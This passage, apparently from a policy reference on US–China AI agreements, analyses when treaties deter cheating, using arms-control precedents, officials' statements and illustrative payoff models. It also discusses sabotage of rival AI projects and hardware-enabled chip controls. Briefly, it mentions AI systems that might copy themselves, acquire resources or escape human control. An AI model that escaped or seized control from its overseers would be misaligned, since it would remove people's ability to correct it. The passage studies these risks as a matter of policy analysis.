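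Suppose cheating is worth 10 if it succeeds, and other states have a 70% chance of catching it. If they respond only by restoring the balance, so that a caught cheater gains nothing, cheating is still worth 3 on average. To deter it, they must leave a caught cheater at least 4.3 worse off than before. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. With AI, even restoring the balance may be difficult, because nobody can be sure that a state has deleted every copy of a model, whereas foreign officials can watch it scrap a battleship.

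*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) is somewhat more optimistic, because international organizations and better-targeted sanctions had given governments more ways to respond to violations. But Roberts points out that a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, so the others have little reason to help punish it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government still tends to avoid confronting violators to protect the negotiating process.

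### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it, and the programme continued until around the end of the Soviet Union. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

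The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Officials doubted that weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that further development would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. American compliance is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone.

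The Soviet decision is hard to explain with any theory based on how much a country expects to gain by cheating. Without independent evidence of what Soviet leaders expected, the explanation that they valued these weapons more would fit anything they did. Some may have acted from fear. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

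The compliance condition explains cheating better when one considers the penalty. With no inspections and little chance of punishment, even a small expected gain would make cheating worthwhile. A government that thinks an AI lead is worth little might likewise break an agreement if it saw little risk of being punished.

This case resembles secret AI research more closely than the others do. The work could take place in ordinary laboratories, and the line between permitted defensive research and forbidden weapons research was unclear. The case also shows that a closed state can keep a very large project going for years without leaks stopping it.

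### Why warships were easier to limit

Naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size and number of large warships. They had no inspections, yet they held down spending on these ships for over a decade. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the fact that the ships took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide. The British navy expected to hear of any new battleship from one source or another. A cheater could gain little before its rivals noticed and started building too.

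Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making military ones, and conscription let a country enlarge its army quickly. Verifying limits on either would have required inspectors, but Britain feared that they would discover how few military supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

The naval limits ended when Japan left openly. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and many Japanese officers resented this. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. It began work on the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in 1937, and the ship entered service in December 1941. By then the United States was building a navy much too large for Japan to match.

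Japan's behavior fits the theory only in part. Japan did not expect to outbuild its rivals quickly, and it should have foreseen an arms race with a much richer country. Its leaders appear to have overestimated what they would gain, or to have cared more about equal status than about the balance of forces. Good monitoring prevented large-scale secret cheating, but it could not keep a government in the agreement once that government no longer accepted the terms.

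The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Nixon had negotiated the treaty partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Thirty years later, the United States wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for leaving. A party to an AI agreement might similarly stop supporting it if that party came to believe it was far ahead.

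### Why monitoring doesn't always solve the problem

Coe and Vaynman argue that two states could always find an arms agreement that both would keep if inspectors could catch all cheating immediately and learned nothing else of military value. This would be true even if one state could quickly gain a decisive advantage by arming. A state that cheated would face the same arms race it would have faced without an agreement, and both states would rather avoid the cost of that race.

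As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two states have 100 units to divide, and an open race would waste 20 of them, leaving the stronger state with 70 and the weaker with 10. An agreement can give the stronger state up to 90 without leaving the weaker one worse off than it would be in the race. If the stronger state cheats, it gets 95 if nobody notices, but 70 if its rival notices in time and the race begins.

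The stronger state will comply in return for 90 if its chance of getting caught is at least 20%. If an open race wastes only 5 and leaves the weaker state with 25, the stronger state can get at most 75 from an agreement, and it will comply only if its chance of getting caught is at least 80%. So the same temptation to cheat is much easier to control when racing would harm both sides a lot.

Real inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, which creates what Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency–security trade-off*. A state must reveal enough to reassure its rival without helping the rival attack it. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for hiding his weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed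 the inspections even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles left out an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. At one Soviet factory, inspectors instead used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

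### How well the record fits, and how much of it applies to AI

| Agreement or proposal | What a violator could gain | How quickly | Likely penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An atomic bomb | About 12 months after seizing a plant | Punishment without a veto | No agreement |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Better weapon designs | Months | Others resume testing | The Soviet Union left openly |
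| Limited test ban, 1963 | Little, since underground tests were legal | Years | Others resume testing | The three original signatories stopped atmospheric tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unclear | Years | Almost none | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Naval treaties | More battleships | Four years or more for each ship | An arms race | Limits on large ships mostly held until Japan left |

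The limited test ban and the first decade of the naval treaties fit the theory best, because rivals could detect and counter most of what cheating offered. The moratorium fits reasonably well, since the Soviet Union thought it was behind and expected only a mild penalty. The Soviet biological programme fits only if the lack of a penalty explains it, and Japan's exit from the naval treaties fits only if its leaders misjudged the gain. Five cases are too few to rule out luck or domestic politics as the cause.

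The table also lacks the most relevant case, a state that signed an agreement and then found that a few months of cheating might let it dominate everyone else. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan before it had anything to violate, and the states that did violate agreements could expect at most a limited advantage. Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow treaties applies here too, since the limits that lasted were mostly ones that states found fairly easy to accept.

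The naval treaties are an encouraging precedent for limits on AI hardware, because large data centers and their power supplies are visible, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Chips might also one day prove how a state has used them without revealing what it trained. Better algorithms are harder to detect, and the records that would expose a secret training run may also contain a laboratory's most valuable methods. Daley adds that AI helps inspectors spot violations but also helps them deduce secrets from whatever they are allowed to see.

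Daley expects a state that foresees a lasting and decisive lead to refuse monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, its rival could still persuade it to join an agreement by offering enough in return. But suppose that, out of a total value of 100, the leader expects to get 79 from an open race and its rival expects 1, with the other 20 wasted. The leader would reject any agreement that gave it less than 79, so the rival would have to accept at most 21 and trust the leader to keep giving it that share.

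## What do governments believe about the prize, and how would those beliefs change when the agreement activates?

The leader in that example rejects any deal worth less than the 79 it expects from an open race, so it matters a lot how a real government would estimate what a race is worth to it. Officials don't publish such estimates, and outsiders have to infer them from speeches, plans and decisions about which chips to export. They can easily get this wrong. A government that expects a decisive lead has reason to keep quiet to avoid alarming its rival, and one that expects very little may still talk of a race to justify spending on AI.

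### What American officials have stated

The strongest American statement that the prize is large came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but does not make policy. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, by which it meant AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

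In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It expected the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and to gain economically and militarily. Much of the plan concerns building data centers, getting American industries to adopt AI and selling American systems to allies. Despite the wording of its goal, the plan is closer to RAND's diffusion marathon than to a sprint for decisive strategic advantage.

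Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, Berkowitz reports. In September 2026 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, much of the prize is avoiding the harm of being behind.

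None of these officials claimed that a few months' lead would let the United States dominate China. Their use of "super intelligence" is not evidence that they believe this, because the administration uses the term for AI of every kind.

### The September summit and what followed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with the AI dialogue seventh. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, next in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same except that it uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term.

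It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October a reporter asked a Chinese spokesperson for the date of the first meeting and was referred to another department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still due.

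Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The governments may count the leaders' conversation about AI as the promised exchange. Neither government has publicly explained who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what would happen after an alert.

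Bessent said the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he is probably right. Both countries can keep the promise and still race as fast as they like, so we can infer little from it about how much either would give up to win.

On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips also took effect that day.

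### What Chinese officials have stated

China's main official text on AI, the "AI Plus" guidelines issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, is mostly about adoption. The initiative is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines set a target for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for AGI or superintelligence. A government that believed only in Ding's theory might write much the same document.

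Chinese officials have also acknowledged that humans could lose control of AI. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, includes the risk that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition over AI could become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

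In diplomacy, Beijing presents AI as something to share. After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November 2026, the foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, 2026).

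These statements are weak evidence that Chinese leaders expect a small prize. A country that is behind gains from shared technology and from anything that slows the leader, so it has reason to call for both even if it thinks a lead would be decisive.

### What each government's conduct suggests

Governments' actions can be better evidence of their beliefs than speeches, because actions require giving something up. The United States gives up sales to China by restricting its best chips, and few governments would do this for a lead they thought worthless. But the restrictions would also make sense to officials who worried only about better missiles and cyberattacks, so they don't show that Washington thinks an AI lead would be decisive.

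China's chip purchases suggest that Beijing doesn't expect the next two years to decide the balance of power. If it did, it would have a strong reason to buy every good chip on offer. Yet Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced Nvidia AI chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. But orders may also be low because Chinese officials distrust American chips, or expect Washington to cut off the supply as soon as their companies depend on it.

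Some Chinese companies talk about AI more like American ones do. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. His statement shows that the idea of superintelligence is familiar in China, but it doesn't show that party leaders plan around it.

### What China might expect from an American lead

Delaney forecasts about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence alone. He defines disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. He expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of what AI can do over the coming years, but thinks they may still find the idea of a decisive advantage hard to take seriously.

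Delaney expects the fear to develop for several reasons. American laboratories are probably not secure enough to hide their progress from Chinese intelligence. A takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice it. And if the Americans lost control of their system, China might be disempowered anyway.

Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could be caught by surprise. It is also easier for spies to report how many chips a laboratory has than to predict how superintelligence would change the balance of power.

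If China comes to fear disempowerment, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it would attack or sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these two figures by his estimate of the chance that China comes to fear disempowerment gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The chance of an attack isn't higher partly because China might expect to catch up quickly by stealing the leading model, which would give it less reason to attack.

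Beliefs about how the winner would use its lead also matter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest point out that a rival has little reason to fear an American lead unless it believes that decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it against that rival.

If a rival gave each of these three conditions a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the danger would be 12.5%. If the research-automation trigger then fired and the rival became 90% sure of the first two, with the third still at 50%, the danger would rise to about 40%. To bring it back to 12.5%, the United States would have to convince the rival that the chance of America using its advantage against them was only about 15%. American promises would therefore have to become much more convincing when the rival had the most reason to doubt them.

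Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is a form of the commitment problem described earlier. Once the United States has far more power, the penalty for breaking a promise may look trivial. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking the promise if doing so seemed to benefit them.

The second is the type shift problem. Even if today's leaders are sincere, they may be replaced or change their minds when domination becomes possible. Some actions could reassure a rival whatever U.S. leaders intend, by making it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its lead to dominate. Patell and Guest consider the most effective of these actions speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

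The case is easier if the rival expects the American lead to be temporary, because the promise then has to hold only until the rival catches up. It is harder if the rival treats American companies as part of the state. For example, Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo's mastery of the board game Go as a sign of American national power, although a private company, DeepMind, had built the program.

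### What developers expect

Governments get much of their information about AI from the companies that build it. Two governments could agree about what AI can already do and still expect very different progress over the next few years. A government advised mainly by developers who foresee an intelligence explosion would probably expect a larger prize than one whose advisers share Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology.

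Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes both the prize and the danger seriously. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". According to Semafor's summary, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By the time he published *We must pace the frontier* in September, he had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing companies could hold safety talks.

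Someone who fears both a Chinese lead and loss of control would welcome a halt if there were proof that China was complying, but would be among the first to want to abandon it if China might be breaking it.

### When governments are wrong about each other

An agreement can fail if only one side thinks the lead is decisive, because that side will break it and the other can anticipate this. It can also fail when neither side thinks so, if each suspects that the other does. In the first example in this reference, a state that values winning at 2 will keep the agreement if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose both states value winning at 2, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other values it at 10 and will certainly cheat. Each then sees at most a 60% chance that the other will comply, so both break an agreement that both would have preferred to keep.

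Smaller doubts can add up to the same result. Suppose each state thinks there is only a 25% chance that its rival believes the prize is large. That leaves a 75% chance that the rival complies, which is enough to sustain the agreement. But a rival that believes the prize is small may still be too suspicious to comply. If each state puts the chance of that at 15%, its estimate of compliance falls to 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, and the agreement fails.

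Such a mistake is hard to correct by talking, because even a government that secretly thinks the lead is decisive would say it is worth little so that its rival doesn't race.

Each side already seems to speculate about the other in this way. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Paraná (2026) argues that talk of a race can bring one about, because speeding up seems rational to both countries if each assumes the other will take advantage of any restraint.

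Bargaining habits could also cause misunderstandings. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised the United States for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the former Chinese diplomat Shen Weizhong explains that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step, and that holding back concessions gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. This approach is reasonable in trade, but if China shut down its AI training in stages while it waited to see what the United States did, Washington might mistake the delay for an attempt to break out.

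### The trigger as evidence

So far we have treated governments' beliefs as fixed, but they would learn something about AI from the trigger firing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff when it signs an agreement. It also thinks the trigger has an 80% chance of firing within five years if takeoff will be fast, and a 20% chance if it will be slow.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Takeoff is fast in 20 of them and slow in the other 80. The trigger fires in 16 of the fast futures and 16 of the slow ones. Once the trigger fires, the government knows it is in one of these 32 futures. Half of them have a fast takeoff, so its estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff should rise from 20% to 50%.

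If the prize is worth 100 in a fast takeoff and 5 in a slow one, its expected value rises from 24 to 52.5. The table shows how this increase depends on the strength of the association between the trigger and fast takeoff. The last column applies the earlier compliance condition, assuming an 80% chance of punishment and no added risk of catastrophe. It also assumes that the cheater gains 100 if takeoff is fast, in which case nobody can punish it, and gains nothing if takeoff is slow.

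| How likely the trigger is to fire in a fast takeoff, compared with a slow one | Chance of fast takeoff once it fires | Expected prize | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% | 15.6 | 16 |
| Equally likely | 20% | 24 | 31 |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 36.7 | 63 |
| Four times as likely | 50% | 52.5 | 125 |
| Eight times as likely | 67% | 68.3 | 250 |

In the fourth row, the government starts with roughly Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion and ends close to Kokotajlo's. The penalty needed to deter a violation becomes four times as large, even though the treaty is the same and the government has reasoned correctly throughout.

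A careful government could foresee this when it signs. The expected prize of 24 is a probability-weighted average of 52.5, its value if the trigger fires, and about 10.6, its value if the trigger doesn't fire. Because the limits bind only if the trigger fires, negotiators should consider whether the agreement could survive a prize of 52.5. A penalty that matches beliefs at signing will be much too small.

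The same news can also widen the disagreement between two governments. Suppose one starts with a 20% chance of fast takeoff and the other with 5%, and both consider the trigger four times as likely with a fast takeoff as without one. After the trigger, the first government's estimate rises to 50% and the second's to about 17%. Their expected prizes rise from 24 and 9.8 to 52.5 and 21.5, so the difference between them more than doubles.

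Real governments may not update their beliefs this neatly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Officials who work closely with AI laboratories would probably revise their estimates within days, but a legislature might take months to approve stronger penalties.

### When the trigger makes a decisive lead look less likely

The estimate rises in this example only because the government expects the trigger to fire sooner if takeoff is fast. The estimate could instead fall, depending on how AI reached the milestone. Suppose that AI agents took more than a year to go from doing half of a leading laboratory's research tasks to doing the nine-tenths that fires the trigger. If a delay that long has a 10% chance in a fast takeoff and a 60% chance in a slow one, the estimate falls from 20% to 4%, and the expected prize falls to 8.8.

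If the agreement activates at a milestone that developers can reach by training for the test, its activation should hardly change anyone's mind about whether an AI lead is decisive, because developers would reach the milestone about as often either way. If Chinese and American systems reach it within weeks of each other, a government may conclude that followers copy quickly and that a cheater would not keep its lead for long.

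The most reassuring evidence would be a long period in which AI did most of the research and progress still didn't speed up. But a halt that takes effect at the trigger prevents anyone from observing this. If the trigger raises a government's estimate of the chance that a lead would be decisive to 50%, the estimate may stay there for as long as the halt lasts, even if the fear is unfounded.

### What happens when rivals learn how close they are

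Governments would probably have to compare their AI systems to agree that the trigger condition had been met, and each would learn something about its position in the race. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their model's formulas for two teams and a *μ* of 0.5.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
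|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 83% | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety, which forces a stronger team to cut safety as well. When both capabilities are known, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows before the laggard would rather take the risks needed to overtake it than lose. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 means 20%.

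In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also allows for luck, and finds information less consistently harmful. This makes sense, because a small difference in speed matters less when luck can outweigh it.

These models describe open races, so they apply mainly to what would happen if an agreement broke down. Under an agreement, governments also need to know whether their rival has stopped, and knowing that it has can keep a frightened state from cheating. But it may be difficult to share safety information without also revealing capabilities. If China used the new channel to warn the United States that one of its models had escaped control, the Americans would learn about a danger they might share, and that China had a model capable of escaping.

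## Which penalties and treaty designs could hold under each view?

A penalty that looked large enough at signing may no longer deter any state after the triggering event. Deterrence then depends on how large a penalty other states can impose, and on whether it harms a violator before that state becomes too strong to punish.

### What each belief requires

The table applies the compliance condition to three beliefs about an AI lead. It keeps the 80% chance of punishment from earlier examples and leaves out the risk of catastrophe. It also assumes that the worst penalty other states can credibly threaten is 50, half the value of a decisive lead.

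| Belief about an AI lead | Gain from cheating | Chance of a lead that nobody can punish | Penalty needed | Is 50 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive and quick | 100 | 30% | about 54 | No |
| Slow takeoff that still ends in dominance | 100 | 10% | about 14 | Yes |
| Rivals catch up | 5 | 0% | about 6 | Yes |

The prize is as large in the middle row as in the first, but takeoff lasts years, so other states have time to respond. Their response is assumed to cut the cheater's chance of winning from 30% to 10%. If they waste the time, the chance stays at 30% and the necessary penalty is 54, as in the first row. In the last row, the cheater is sure of its small gain, but that gain does not protect it from punishment, so the penalty only has to exceed 5 divided by 0.8.

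In the first row, the penalty of 50 is only slightly too small. It would deter a government that put its chance of an unpunishable lead at 25%, since a penalty of 42 would be enough. If the government put that chance at 35%, it would cheat, because deterring it would take a penalty of 67. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within ten percentage points, so relying on a penalty of 50 would be a gamble.

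### Trade and chip sanctions

Sanctions can hurt a great deal, but they work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006. The pressure became severe in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and American sanctions drove away other buyers. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. Iran accepted interim limits in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. By then it had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, up from a few hundred in 2006.

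North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledge in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

A violator cut off from new AI chips would keep the chips it already has, which remain useful for a few years. A state that needs only six more months of research would lose little in that time. The United States also already withholds its best chips from China, whether or not China breaks an agreement, so it could threaten to withhold only the less advanced ones.

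Other countries would find it much harder to punish the United States or China than Iran, because they depend on trade with both. Both countries could also veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. Still, if rivals usually catch up with the AI leader, sanctions could be enough to deter violations. A violator might well lose more from a year of disrupted trade than it could gain from a temporary edge in cyber weapons.

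### A resumed race

The injured state can also resume its own AI development without anyone else's help. This is a rather weak punishment, for the reason Iklé gave about restoring the balance, and it may also be too dangerous to carry out.

In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives a country that discovers a secret advance a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it stays paused. Restarting raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, but the country recovers its half share of control, so the threat to restart is believable.

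Gan then applies the much higher risks from the takeoff scenario behind the model, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The injured country would rather stay paused and let the cheater advance than race. The cheater knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat of a race to deter cheating, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. A danger great enough to make both countries want a pause can therefore remove one of their main ways of enforcing it.

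A delay in restarting also weakens the threat. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last until month 18.9 if the injured country restarts immediately, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two. Governments could keep research teams and chips ready for a quick restart, though the same preparations would help a government planning to cheat.

### Sabotage

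Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will break AI treaties unless somebody threatens force. They expect a standoff like nuclear deterrence, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They think the United States and China are already in this position.

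"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious attacks on an AI project. A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model or its training data, or have hackers quietly spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the software that controls a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missiles come near the top of the ladder. The quieter attacks are hard to recognize because training often gives disappointing results even without interference.

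Sabotage works mainly by reducing the cheater's chance of winning. In the earlier example, deterring a state with a 60% chance of gaining an unpunishable lead requires a penalty of 188. If rivals had a 60% chance of stopping the project, which is Delaney's figure for a frightened China delaying American AI, the cheater's chance of winning would fall to 24% and the necessary penalty to 39. If rivals discovered only half of all violations, the cheater's chance would fall only to 42%, and the necessary penalty would be 91.

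Sabotage can take effect within days, but only if the attacker has prepared. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Satellites can find a data center but cannot show what software is running in it. Delaney notes that a government probably needs spies inside the project to learn that.

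A rival might still not attack, partly because there is no obvious point in AI's progress at which to do so. The leading state could exploit this by expanding its training so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never did so. Washington might also take a Chinese threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" and done little to follow through.

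A state could try to protect its AI project by building its data center underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage anyway, only the threat of missiles would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

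The strategy also conflicts with protecting AI models from theft. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work has a reason to oppose the strongest cybersecurity, because it would keep out saboteurs. But weak security would also let in thieves, including those working for a government that had broken the agreement.

### Military force

Missiles could destroy an ordinary data center quickly, and Hendrycks and colleagues think no existing defence could protect one from hypersonic missiles. States have attacked weapons programmes before. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these attacks are weak evidence about whether anyone would bomb the United States or China.

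MIRI's draft treaty includes terms meant to make force more acceptable. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. Except in emergencies, that member should first try measures such as sanctions. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members agree not to treat the attack as aggression. A government that had already broken the rest of the treaty might not keep that last promise when it was the one under attack.

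Force is the only penalty that could come close to offsetting the value of a decisive lead, but using it might harm the enforcing state as much as the violator. A government would probably consider force only if it thought the alternative was permanent domination or loss of control.

### Whether the penalty arrives in time

*Breakout time* is the time a state needs, from the moment it starts to violate, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. The violator then needs further time to turn its lead into safety from punishment, for example by building defences or by making its economy independent of foreign trade. A penalty works only if

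detection time + response time < breakout time + conversion time,

where the response time runs until the penalty actually hurts.

Suppose inspectors take four months to discover a secret project that needs six months to break out. If the violator then needs another three months to make itself safe from penalties, other states have five months after the discovery for a penalty to work. Sabotage might work that quickly, but sanctions like those on Iran would not. If the violator instead needs another five years, even slow sanctions could work. Two governments that agree about breakout time can therefore disagree about whether sanctions deter, if one expects AI to produce military dominance in months and the other expects it to take years.

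Gan uses a stricter rule that leaves out conversion time, so the injured country must restart before a secret follower overtakes it. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

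Even in Gan's model, overtaking the leader doesn't have to be decisive. If the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and nobody responds, it passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower benefits only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

### Whether other states would bother to punish

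If rivals usually catch up, a small penalty is enough to deter violations, but other states also have less reason to impose it. Few governments would sacrifice trade with China to punish a violation they expected to matter for only a few months. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a treaty can fail when punishment is unlikely, even if the gain from breaking it is unclear.

With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 10, the chance of punishment must be at least 50% to deter a violation. If other states would punish only one violation in five, they would need a penalty of 25, which is out of proportion to a violation they consider minor. But if they are right about the size of the prize, the violation does them little harm.

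The worrying combination is a violator that thinks a lead would be decisive and other states that don't. Suppose the violator sees a 30% chance of winning an unpunishable lead, as in the first row of the table, but expects only a 30% chance of punishment if it fails. The necessary penalty then rises from 54 to 143. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties in advance and making them automatic, so that nobody has to be persuaded after a violation that it matters.

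### Chips that report violations or prevent them

A treaty can reduce the gain from cheating rather than increase the penalty. One proposal is to put a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from doing something forbidden. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, compares two ways to base an agreement on such chips, to see which would least increase the first defecting state's chance of winning the race.

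In a *verification-based* agreement, the chips only report how they are used, and the other states respond if the reports show a violation or a state stops supplying them. A *ruleset-based* agreement uses chips that block forbidden work, such as a large training run that has not passed safety checks. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the members.

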